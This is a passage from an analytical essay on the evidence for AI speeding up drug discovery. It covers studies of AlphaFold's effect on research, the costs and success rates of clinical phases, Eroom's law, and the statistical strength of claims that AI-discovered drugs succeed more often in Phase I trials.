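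The study is also limited to testing whether drug researchers moved towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed. It wouldn't capture the work of an AI-native biotech that uses software to design better molecules for a familiar target. Hill and Stein would have found the same thing even if Insilico's benchmarks were entirely accurate.

If drug researchers did ignore the newly covered proteins, Hill and Stein think it is more likely because a structure isn't enough to start a drug project than because biologists had already solved the structures of all the useful targets. They doubt the second explanation, citing an American research programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. Besides a structure, a company needs evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and for a little-studied protein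 that evidence may not exist yet. Papers linking the newly covered proteins to disease increased sharply in 2024, so biologists may now be filling the gap.

The second explanation seems more convincing, though the interval is so wide that there may be nothing to explain. Hill went further in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), arguing that "there is no single task that you could fully automate" to meaningfully change the rate of drug discovery. He may well be right, but his data on one tool can't support such a broad claim.

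### What AlphaFold's users did

Another large study compared researchers instead of proteins. David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, presented early results as a poster at the Metascience 2025 conference and published the full report that November. Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, supported the work. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, the lab kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

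Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used citations to identify researchers who built on AlphaFold 2, and compared them with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher. This finding and the flat total that Hill and Stein found can both be true if AlphaFold users are a minority. For example, if they had produced a fifth of all deposits, a 45% increase in their submissions would have raised the total by 9%, which is easy to miss in a count that fluctuates from quarter to quarter.

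The users may also have been unusually productive to begin with. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they can't be certain whether AlphaFold makes researchers more productive or productive researchers adopt it. Separate research by Zhengyi Yu, cited by Hill and Stein, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Hill and Stein's own comparison doesn't depend on who chose to use AlphaFold, so it is the better guide to what AlphaFold caused.

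Both studies show that interest moved towards less familiar proteins, but the Innovation Growth Lab's results on practical uses look more favourable. Papers that built on AlphaFold were almost twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited by a clinical article, a result Google DeepMind (2025) repeats in its own account. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no significant increase in clinical citations for individual researchers or laboratories. Clinical articles in their data also include observational studies and work on human samples, so a citation may have nothing to do with a new drug.

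The link with patents was clearer. AlphaFold papers, and the work of the researchers behind them, were 23 to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent. But other recent advances in structural biology showed similar increases, which suggests that inventors cite new methods in general. The conference abstract (Richardson and Ampudia, 2025, in *AI in science*) reported no notable rise in patenting compared with established methods that don't use AI. This doesn't contradict the ChEMBL result, because an inventor can cite a paper about a protein without testing any compounds on it.

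### Familiar proteins or new ones

A third study suggests that AlphaFold has not drawn scientists towards unexplored proteins. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein that it predicts well from end to end, they estimate that deposits of experimental structures rose by 41%, and that further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and the proteins that were solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of solved ones.

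This finding is hard to reconcile with *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026), which concludes that AI predictions have widened the range of structural biology. It conflicts less with Hill and Stein's results, because they left structure papers out of their count of basic research. Laboratories that solve structures may have stayed with familiar proteins while other biologists used the predictions to explore new ones.

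Mohnen and Gans found that structures of proteins with another molecule attached became more common. These include structures of proteins bound to drugs, which chemists use to see where a molecule fits and how to improve it. AlphaFold may therefore be helping drug research mainly on well-known targets, where Hill and Stein's comparison can't detect the effect. However, the attached molecule can also be one that the protein binds naturally. Mohnen and Gans measured only structures, and it is still unknown whether any drug project went faster as a result.

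### Evidence from drug companies

Comparing drug companies would come closer to showing AI's effect on drug research, but there is less evidence of this kind, and it is older. In *AI on Drugs* (2021), the business researchers Bowen Lou and Lynn Wu used patents and job advertisements to estimate how well drug companies could use AI. More capable companies found more new drug-target pairs for preclinical study. The advantage was largest for drugs with a known mechanism and moderately new chemistry. AI helped less when no treatment existed or the drug was entirely new. The advantage came mainly from employees who understood both AI and drug discovery.

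This is evidence of a benefit at the start of the process, but it predates AlphaFold2 and the current generation of design software. A company that hires AI specialists early may also have more money or better managers, which makes the software's contribution difficult to isolate. Many steps also remain between a new drug-target pair and a successful trial. Later research by Matteo Tranchero is consistent with Lou and Wu's findings on skills. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite it for the finding that drug companies with more in-house expertise make better use of discoveries that come from AI. If so, the same tool could help an experienced company much more than a young one.

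### More ideas than laboratories can test

The newest evidence is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Many of its authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, so it isn't independent of the companies that sell AI, and it covers science in general rather than drug research. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half said they used it every day.

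The study had no comparison group, and people may be poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Hall also points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Checking the output uses up some of the time saved. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saved seven hours, a quarter would be an hour and three quarters. The share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean doing a laboratory experiment.

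About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. That fits Hill and Stein's suggestion that drug researchers are waiting for biological evidence that software can't supply. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can run some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder to automate. Drug projects depend heavily on animal work.

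Codreanu told Annelies Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses on these longer lists, though he suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

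## How much would faster discovery speed up or cheapen the whole process?

Insilico says it takes 13 months on average to reach a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for a conventional project. That would save 17 to 35 months, which is most of the time spent finding a candidate but a much smaller share of the whole process. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the whole process at 12 to 15 years on average, and shorter estimates put it at about ten. The saving is 14 to 29% of a ten-year process, or 9 to 19% of a fifteen-year one. A drug that would have taken 12 years would take roughly nine to ten and a half.

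Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the AI-native biotech insitro, gives a similar estimate. *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, reports from her essay that AI can cut development time by 11 to 17%.

A shorter search also reduces the cost of capital. With that cost included, DiMasi and colleagues put research before human trials at $1,098 million per approved drug. If a company made all those payments 17 months closer to approval, that figure would fall by 13%, or $145 million. Making them 35 months closer would cut it by 25%, or $277 million. These savings are 6 to 11% of the total cost of $2,558 million per approved drug. They are upper limits, because the animal safety studies come after the search and would be no closer to approval. The cost of the trials wouldn't change, since they would take just as long.

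### What one approval costs

Failures have a much larger effect on cost than waiting does. If half of all drugs pass a stage, a company has to pay for two drugs at that stage to get one through it. The expected cost of an approval is therefore the cost of each stage, divided by the chance that a drug entering it will pass that stage and all the later ones:

cost per approval = (c₀ + c₁) / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄) + c₂ / (p₂ × p₃ × p₄) + c₃ / (p₃ × p₄) + c₄ / p₄

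Here c₀ is the cost of early research for each drug that reaches human trials. c₁ to c₄ are the costs of Phases I, II and III and of regulatory review, and p₁ to p₄ are the chances of passing each stage.

The most widely used success rates come from a study by BIO, the American biotech trade association, and the data company Informa. It covered 9,704 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. Roughly 52% of drugs passed Phase I, 29% passed Phase II, 58% passed Phase III and 91% passed regulatory review. Multiplying these rates gives an 8.0% likelihood of approval, the share of drugs entering Phase I that eventually reach the market. BIO (2021) gives 7.9%, and the difference is due to rounding.

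The rates have since got worse. For 2014 to 2023, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates of 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% at regulatory review. Together these give a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% likelihood of approval, the lowest in Norstella's series of analyses. About 15 drugs now have to enter Phase I for each one approved, up from about 13.

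The table below combines these newer rates with average costs from the 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues, in 2013 dollars and without the cost of capital. Their early-stage figure of $430 million per approval equals about $51 million for each drug that entered trials. The table leaves out the cost of the review, which is small by comparison.

| Stage | Cost per drug entering trials or the phase | Chance of approval from there | Drugs needed per approval | Cost per approval |
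|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research before trials | $51 million | 6.7% | 15.0 | $766 million |
| Phase I | $25 million | 6.7% | 15.0 | $375 million |
| Phase II | $59 million | 14.2% | 7.1 | $416 million |
| Phase III | $255 million | 50.6% | 2.0 | $504 million |
| Total | | | | about $2,060 million |

The total is well above the $1,395 million that DiMasi and colleagues estimated, because a larger share of drugs fail now than in their sample. It is an illustration, not a new estimate, since the costs and success rates come from different companies and periods.

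### Why Phase II matters most

At the 2011 to 2020 rates, 71 of every 100 drugs entering Phase II fail. If AI cut those failures by a fifth, about 57 would fail and 43 would pass instead of 29, so approvals would rise by a factor of 1.49. The same improvement would have less effect in the other phases because fewer drugs fail there. If a phase has a success rate of p, cutting its failures by a fifth multiplies approvals by 1 + 0.2 × (1 − p) / p.

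| Improvement of one fifth | Approvals at 2011–2020 rates | Approvals at 2014–2023 rates | Fall in cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures in Phase I | × 1.18 | × 1.23 | 10% |
| Fewer failures in Phase II | × 1.49 | × 1.51 | 26% |
| Fewer failures in Phase III | × 1.14 | × 1.16 | 14% |
| Cheaper research before trials | no change | no change | 7% |

The last column uses the newer rates and the costs in the worked example. A company would have to cut the cost of all its early research, including safety studies, by 69% to save as much as it would by avoiding a fifth of its Phase II failures.

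Cheaper discovery still has value. Early research accounts for over a third of the cash spent in this example, and halving its cost would reduce the cost per approval by 19%. That may also be much easier than preventing a fifth of Phase II failures. Comparing stages by equal percentage improvements is convenient, but it doesn't account for which improvements a company can achieve.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the phases as independent. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, a former drug industry analyst who now runs a small biotech, calls this assumption nonsense because companies run Phase II trials precisely to help predict Phase III results. He has worked with John Mellnik on a model that separates good drugs from bad ones. In their model, the chance of passing a stage is the share of good drugs times the chance that a good drug passes, plus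 the share of bad drugs times the chance that a bad one passes by mistake.

Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose 20% of the drugs entering Phase II work. The trial passes 90% of those and 15% of the rest, so 30% pass overall. Phase III then passes 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, for a success rate of 58%. Both success rates are close to the real ones.

Now suppose better targets raise the share of working drugs from 20% to 30%. The Phase II success rate rises by a factor of 1.25, to 37.5%. The drugs entering Phase III are also better, so the Phase III success rate rises to about 68%, and 1.46 times as many drugs pass both phases. If the company instead made Phase II easier to pass, so that 25% of the useless drugs got through, the Phase II success rate would rise to 38%, but only about 5% more drugs would pass both phases, and the company would have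 to pay for 27% more Phase III trials. A higher Phase II success rate is therefore good news only if the drugs have improved.

### Ligands, drugs and decisions

In August 2026, Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and colleagues published a similar comparison, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Their model compared what a company gains if it makes the work faster, cheaper or less prone to failure by the same amount at different stages. The largest gains came from having fewer drugs fail in human trials, above all in and around Phase II. Shaywitz summarised the paper in a column, *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). The researchers called the evidence that AI has had any clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited".

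Much AI work nevertheless focuses on finding ligands, at the opposite end of the process. Shaywitz says this is because researchers have plenty of labelled data there. Machine learning does well when it has enough relevant examples, a clear objective, and feedback that is fast, cheap and reliable. AlphaFold had all of these, because laboratories had spent decades solving protein structures it could learn from, and proteins fold in similar ways across distant species.

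A ligand only has to bind to its target, but a drug also has to be safe and help the patient. The group points out that public databases contain more than a million bioactive ligands, while marketed drugs number in the thousands. AI could add another million ligands without adding many drugs.

Data are scarcest for the questions that decide whether a ligand becomes a drug. The table of available datasets in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: what is realistic, what are illusions?* (Bender and Cortes-Ciriano, 2021) lists 16 million entries for compound activity in ChEMBL, but only 1,036 drugs with information on whether they injure the liver. The liver data are also harder to learn from, because whether a compound harms the liver depends on the dose, the species, the patient's age and what else the patient takes.

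A model can also do well on its data for the wrong reason. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, an analysis ranked the chemical features that distinguish bitter compounds from others, and pieces of sugar rings ranked highest. Many bitter compounds come from plants and other natural sources, where molecules often have sugars attached, so the sugar was mostly a sign of where the compounds had come from. A chemist would notice this mistake quickly, but the same kind is harder to spot with a property such as toxicity.

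Shaywitz and his colleagues therefore distinguish between validating a model and validating the process that uses it. Validating a model means checking its predictions against known answers. Two models can get nearly the same overall score even though one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting those with a hidden problem. A team choosing its first 20 compounds to make needs the first model, while a team about to begin animal studies probably needs the second. Validating the process means showing that the model improved a decision, for example by leading the team to drop a weak project sooner. Researchers don't attempt this in most published tests of AI in this field, so it is hard to translate better scores into a higher p₂ in the formula.

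### Eroom's law and predictive validity

Drug research has had powerful new tools before, but in 2012 Scannell and his co-authors showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI puts the total fall at roughly 80-fold. Scannell told Lubroth that approvals per billion dollars have been roughly flat since about 2010.

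During the decline, scientists got vastly better at reading DNA, determining protein structures and screening compounds. Scannell attributes the decline to four causes other than these tools. A new drug has to compete with a growing stock of cheap old ones, which he calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators became more cautious after the thalidomide disaster, and highly profitable companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. Companies also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's odds of working in patients, which he calls the basic research brute-force bias. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in early-stage biotechs, names the rising cost of clinical development as the main cause.

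Optimists need to explain why AI would raise the industry's output when DNA sequencing didn't. But the history doesn't prove that AI will fail too, because nobody can know whether the decline would have been steeper without the earlier tools.

Scannell's own explanation is predictive validity, which is how well a laboratory or computer result forecasts what will happen in patients. He calculated that raising the correlation between a test's results and clinical outcomes by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening a hundred times more compounds. (A correlation of 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect.)

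A simplified version of the calculation shows how this can be true. A laboratory tests N compounds and picks the one with the best score. If the correlation between scores and real quality is r, the expected quality of the winner is

r × m(N)

where quality is in standard deviations above the average compound, and m(N) is the highest value one would expect among N random draws from a bell curve. The important thing about m(N) is that it grows very slowly. It is 3.85 for 10,000 compounds and 4.86 for a million.

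| Compounds tested | Correlation with results in patients | Expected quality of the best-scoring compound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |

A slightly better test gives almost exactly the same improvement as a hundred times more testing. If the test is an animal model that poorly resembles the human disease, a faster search mainly finds compounds that work in the animal rather than in people. Scannell says that training AI on data from such an animal model "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

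This argument applies to some AI companies more than others. Scannell thinks several first-generation companies chose laboratory tests because they were easy to automate, whether or not the tests were very relevant to patients. But he thinks a good test combined with high throughput would be very powerful, and he is enthusiastic about companies that start from human data. He advises some of the companies he praises, and admits he is mostly guessing about what the others do.

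### Koller's wrong locks

Koller reaches a similar conclusion on biological grounds. Her August 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands* divides the work into three parts: finding a mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and getting the drug to the right patients. AI has made the most visible progress on the second part. Koller writes that the industry has become good at making drugs, but that they often act on the wrong mechanisms.

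Her evidence includes what companies choose to work on. According to her figures, reported by DeepTech, the number of active drug projects worldwide rose from about 11,000 in the mid-2010s to 21,000 in 2024, while the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year fell from about 100 to 30. According to Shaywitz, about a quarter of drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

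Koller argues that even a very capable AI couldn't work out the missing mechanisms by reading the whole biomedical literature, as some people hope, because scientists have never measured much of the relevant biology. The largest cell atlases cover hundreds of millions of cells, but nearly all of them record cells that haven't been altered. Because a drug alters cells, researchers need to know what happens when they switch off a gene or block a protein, in many types of cell and at different stages of a disease. She estimates that a reasonably complete causal map would take about 1,000 times more data than exist today. She doesn't think companies have to wait for that map, since a good model of a single disease could be enough to find a drug for it.

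Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, because insitro promotes itself on finding targets from large experiments on human cells. After eight years and about $800 million in funding, the company hasn't yet tested a drug of its own in people, so its results don't show whether the approach works. DeepTech's account also goes too far in blaming wrong mechanisms for over 90% of drugs that enter trials and fail. Shaywitz notes that Koller's own review of the evidence lists other reasons why a drug may show no benefit, such as too little of it reaching the tissue, or a badly designed trial. These objections don't undermine her main claim that better chemistry can't rescue a drug with the wrong target, however quickly a company designs it.

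### Booth's traffic jam

Bruce Booth, a partner at the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, believes in AI for drug discovery but expects it to make the industry less productive for the next three to five years. He published his argument in October 2026, and *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises it. He argues that AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company's research department. Because the models work best on well-known targets and types of chemistry, the new candidates tend to target the same proteins. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets.

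All these drugs need toxicology laboratories, manufacturing capacity and, above all, patients willing to join a trial. Better software doesn't increase the supply of any of these. In terms of the formula, Booth is saying that its inputs change as the number of candidates grows. Competition for patients raises the cost of a trial, and a drug that works may still fail commercially because ten similar ones reached the market first. Patients could benefit from choosing among the best of these drugs even if most of the investors lose money.

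Booth compares this with a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that the human genome would flood companies with unproven targets and make research less productive. The comparison is imperfect because companies that used the genome to pursue unfamiliar biology risked choosing targets that did nothing for the disease, whereas the companies Booth describes are crowding around targets with good evidence behind them. More of their drugs should work in patients, so success rates could rise while the number of useful new treatments hardly changes.

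The crowding also started before AI could have caused much of it. a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*, an essay by the drug company Formation Bio, says that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio has built its business around clinical development, so it benefits if investors see trials as the bottleneck. But the figures do support Booth on one point, since doubling the number of candidates wasn't enough to raise approvals.

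### Could AI improve the later stages too?

All of these critics accept that AI could do more than design molecules. The most valuable use would be choosing better targets. Shaywitz writes that a drug is substantially more likely to succeed in trials when there is strong evidence that its target drives the disease, and AI can help researchers find such evidence in genetic and clinical data. insitro looks for signals of disease in patient data, then alters genes in human cells to see which changes reverse the signs of disease. Koller has said that the company dropped one highly ranked target when a closer look showed that the data didn't establish cause and effect. This is a sensible way to try to avoid a Phase II failure, but only trials can show whether it works.

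Better molecules could also help, since some drugs fail because they never reach the tissue at a useful dose. The industry's success rate in Phase I is 47%, while Pearlman cites 80 to 90% for a small sample of AI-discovered drugs. If that higher rate held up and later success rates stayed the same, approvals per drug entering trials would rise by 70 to 90%. The assumption about later rates is weak, because a higher pass rate in Phase I may just send more ineffective drugs to Phase II.

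AI could also pick out the patients most likely to respond. A drug that helps one patient in five may look useless in a trial of everyone with the disease, but impressive if the trial enrolls only the patients it helps. Scannell guesses that Noetik, a startup that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, is among the companies starting from good human data. *AI After Drug Development*, by Noetik employee Abhishaike Mahajan, discusses uses of AI beyond finding candidates. But a company has to identify likely responders before the trial, and a rule that fits past patients can fail on new ones.

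Running trials faster is a less ambitious goal but could save a lot of time. In DiMasi and colleagues' averages, Phases I to III take 81 months, so cutting that by a fifth would save 16 months, nearly as much as the lower estimate for Insilico's faster search. A month saved in Phase III is also worth more than a month saved in discovery, because it brings forward the return on everything the company has already spent. Shaywitz expects AI to help with finding patients, choosing hospitals, drafting regulatory documents and managing data. *Beyond Discovery* (Morris, 2026) reports that investors are becoming interested too, but their expectations are much weaker evidence than a measured reduction in trial times.

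Software can't remove some of the delay. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* compares trials with housing in London, where builders have long known how to build homes but planning rules stop them. Biology also limits how fast a trial can go. If a disease takes three years to get noticeably worse, a trial that waits for that change will take about three years, however efficiently a company runs it.

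The way round that limit is to use an earlier sign that the drug is working, such as a blood protein whose level predicts how the disease will progress. AI might find such biomarkers, but someone then has to show that they predict the later outcome, which means following patients until that outcome is known. Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, recalls that a team wanted a lot of evidence before it would stop a project because of one. Regulators ask for far more before they let a biomarker replace the usual measure of success in a trial.

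It is also hard to make money from this work. Oncology researchers told Scannell that they knew their disease models were poor. But if they paid for a better one, competitors could learn the target from the first trial results and make their own drugs against it. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, governments and groups of companies may have to pay for better tests instead.

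## Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often in trials?

Most claims that AI-discovered drugs do better in human trials go back to one paper, which Jayatunga and colleagues wrote with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and published in *Drug Discovery Today* in June 2024. They reported that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, compared with a historical industry rate of 40 to 65%. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is roughly normal. A short BCG notice by Meier, Markey and van Langen, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, calls the work "a first analysis", which is fair because the Phase I rate comes from 24 molecules and the Phase II rate from ten.

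### What the 2024 paper counted

Jayatunga and colleagues grouped the 75 molecules in their tally by what AI had contributed (the target, a small molecule, a biologic such as an antibody, a vaccine, or a new use for an existing drug) to see whether this affected success. According to the summary in *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a molecule could belong to several groups. With 24 results spread over five overlapping groups, any comparison would have been very weak.

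The same summary gives the counts as of December 2023. The intervals in the table are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| | Molecules that had completed the phase | Successful | Success rate | 95% interval | Historical rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 | 87.5% | 68 to 97% | 40 to 65% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12 to 74% | 30 to 40% |

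The meaning of "successful" is not entirely clear, because companies drop drugs for many reasons. According to the summary, the Phase I failures often stemmed from business decisions, and several of the Phase II drugs were stopped because of changed priorities or operational problems. The paper's failures therefore include at least some business decisions, and excluding those would raise AI's success rates. For example, if business decisions accounted for two of the three Phase I failures and three of the six Phase II failures, the rates would be 21 of 22 (95%) in Phase I and 4 of 7 (57%) in Phase II.

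But excluding drugs dropped for business reasons from only one side of the comparison would be wrong. The BIO study counts a drug as passing a phase only if its developer moves it to the next one, so it also counts a drug shelved for lack of money as a failure. "Business reasons" can also be a polite description of disappointing data, since a company with an impressive drug can usually find someone to pay for the next trial.

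The Phase I success rate also depends on whether success means completing the trial with good safety results or moving on to Phase II. Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, a drug from Exscientia, after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile, so it would count as a success by the first standard and a failure by the second. A comparison has to use the same standard for both groups. With only 24 molecules, reclassifying one changes the rate by about four percentage points.

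### What 24 and ten molecules can show

The Phase I result is too high to attribute to chance if the historical rate is anywhere near the middle of the usual range. The strength of the evidence depends on the historical rate chosen. The table shows how often 24 ordinary drugs would produce 21 or more successes by chance.

| Success rate of ordinary drugs in Phase I | Source of the rate | Chance of 21 or more successes in 24 |
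|---|---|---|
| 40% | bottom of the range in the 2024 paper | about 1 in 470,000 |
| 52% | BIO, for 2011 to 2020 | about 1 in 3,500 |
| 65% | top of the range in the 2024 paper | about 1 in 75 |
| 70% | FDA's rule of thumb | about 1 in 24 |

The last rate comes from the FDA's general guide to drug trials, which AIAIAI.FYI cites. It is a round number meant for the public, and more detailed studies give lower rates. Still, using it instead of BIO's average shrinks the advantage from 35 percentage points to 17 or 18.

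The Phase II result is much less informative. Its interval, 12 to 74%, is consistent with the drug industry having become far worse at picking targets or having solved most of the problem. At BIO's Phase II success rate of 29%, ten ordinary drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Around 140 completed Phase II programmes would be needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 29%. The common summary that AI helps in Phase I but not in Phase II therefore goes beyond the data, which give some support for a benefit in Phase I but don't show whether there is one in Phase II.

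These calculations also wrongly assume that the molecules are a random sample of AI-discovered drugs. They are the ones that finished first, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that a substantial part of the outcome data came from company announcements rather than independent registries. Companies announce a successful trial quickly, but they can leave a disappointing drug on the pipeline page for a year or more. If by December 2023 they had quietly given up on another five drugs still listed in Phase I, the true success rate would have been 21 of 29, or 72%.

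### Whether the comparison is fair

Even a reliable rate of 87.5% wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because the drugs in the sample differ from ordinary drugs in other ways. Most obviously, some are repurposed. Doctors have already given these drugs to patients, so a safety trial is less likely to reveal new problems. Repurposed drugs made up only about 15% of the AI pipeline by 2023, but they dominated it before 2020, and the oldest projects are the most likely to have finished their trials.

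Repurposed drugs probably aren't enough to explain the result. If six of the 24 molecules were repurposed and all six succeeded, the rest would still have a success rate of 15 in 18, or 83%, only slightly below the 88% for all 24. The confidence interval would widen to between 59 and 96%, which overlaps with the top of the historical range. Many repurposed drugs skip Phase I, so there may have been fewer than six.

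Familiar targets are a more serious problem. If other companies have already given patients drugs that block a protein, a new company knows that blocking it is reasonably safe. Its own drug may still be toxic for other reasons, but one large risk is gone. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes the Phase I advantage as contested for this reason. It cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes pursue established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety and absorption are less likely. Jayatunga and colleagues list both well-validated targets and better molecules as possible explanations for the advantage.

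The right comparison would be with ordinary drugs aimed at equally familiar targets, but the 2024 paper has no such group. Suppose, for illustration, that those drugs succeeded 80% of the time. That would leave little room for AI-discovered drugs to do better, and a group of 24 ordinary drugs would match or beat the AI result about one time in four, so chance could explain the difference.

Adjusting for the mix of diseases, by contrast, would probably increase AI's advantage. About half of the AI-discovered molecules in Phases I and II were cancer drugs, which fail more often than most, so the group should have done worse than average. The cancer review cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of cancer drugs get through all three phases, compared with BIO's 7.9% likelihood of approval for drugs of all kinds.

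The sample may also be biased against AI because it leaves out large drug companies and firms that use machine learning without advertising it. According to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*, supporters of AI say that Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and Nimbus's psoriasis drug both used AI to some degree, though neither company brands its product that way. Counting such drugs would add some successes, but under so broad a definition most new drugs might soon qualify, leaving few ordinary drugs for comparison.

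Small companies may also be more likely to continue with a drug after a mediocre Phase I trial. A biotech with two drugs could lose half its value by dropping one, while a large drug company with 50 projects would lose little. This would raise the rate at which AI-native biotechs move drugs into Phase II, even if their drugs were no better than others.

### Newer counts

IQVIA, which sells data and research services to drug companies, dealt with that last problem by comparing small companies with each other. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at emerging drug companies had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the most recent three years. Roland calls this a "substantial advantage" over programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. Phase II success rates were about the same for both groups,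 and too few drugs had finished Phase III to analyse.

This is the best evidence since 2024. IQVIA checked that AI had been involved in each programme rather than relying on companies' own claims. The rate is lower than the 87.5% in the 2024 paper, though well within that paper's interval. But Roland describes the group as "relatively small" and gives neither the number of drugs nor the success rate of the programmes without AI, so readers can't calculate how likely the difference is to be due to chance. IQVIA's set of drugs may also overlap with the 2024 paper's.

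IQVIA's comparison doesn't remove the problem of familiar targets. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target scientists already knew. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful did both. The result is therefore consistent with AI designing better molecules, but also with AI companies choosing safer targets. Industry-wide success rates hadn't changed from the year before.

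*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, is another recent count of AI-enabled drugs in trials. It is more independent than BCG's or IQVIA's work because five of its seven authors had no commercial relationships to disclose. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), the count found that 63 companies had taken 117 drugs into trials by 1 December 2025. Of these drugs, 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

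These are completions, not successes, so they don't give a success rate. But they do show how much more precise the Phase I estimate could soon be. If 52 of the 60 had succeeded, the rate would be almost the same as in 2024, but the confidence interval would narrow to roughly 75 to 94%.

The newer count includes eight drugs that had completed Phase II, two fewer than Jayatunga and colleagues had found two years earlier. The total number of completed drugs can't fall over time, so the two groups must have used different rules about which drugs to include or what counts as completion. Combining their counts therefore wouldn't give a reliable trend.

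### What better Phase I results would do for approvals

Jayatunga and colleagues projected that if the success rates they had found continued, the likelihood of approval would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%, according to Dimensions' *AI-discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D*. Santoro (2026), writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, notes that the whole gain comes from Phase I, because the Phase II success rate was ordinary and the projection assumes historical rates for Phase III.

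BIO's rates give a similar but smaller effect. If Phase I success rose from 52% to 87.5% and the other rates stayed the same, the likelihood of approval would rise from 8.0% to 13.4%. It would be 11.5% with IQVIA's Phase I success rate of 75%, and 10.4% with 68%, the bottom of the 2024 paper's interval. Any of these would be a valuable improvement.

All of them assume that the extra drugs passing Phase I are as good as the ones that would have passed anyway. That is reasonable if ordinary drugs fail Phase I because chemists made a toxic molecule for a sound target, since a safer molecule would have the same chance in Phase II as any other drug. But Phase I can also eliminate drugs that don't work. Cancer drugs are usually tested in patients from the start, and a company that sees no tumours shrinking may stop there, though a small biotech might carry on.

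At BIO's rates, 52 of every 100 ordinary drugs entering Phase I pass, and 15 of those pass Phase II. If 75 passed Phase I, as in IQVIA's group, but the additional 23 were all useless, 15 would still pass Phase II. The likelihood of approval would be the same, but the company would have paid for 23 more Phase II trials, and the Phase II success rate would have dropped from 29% to 20%.

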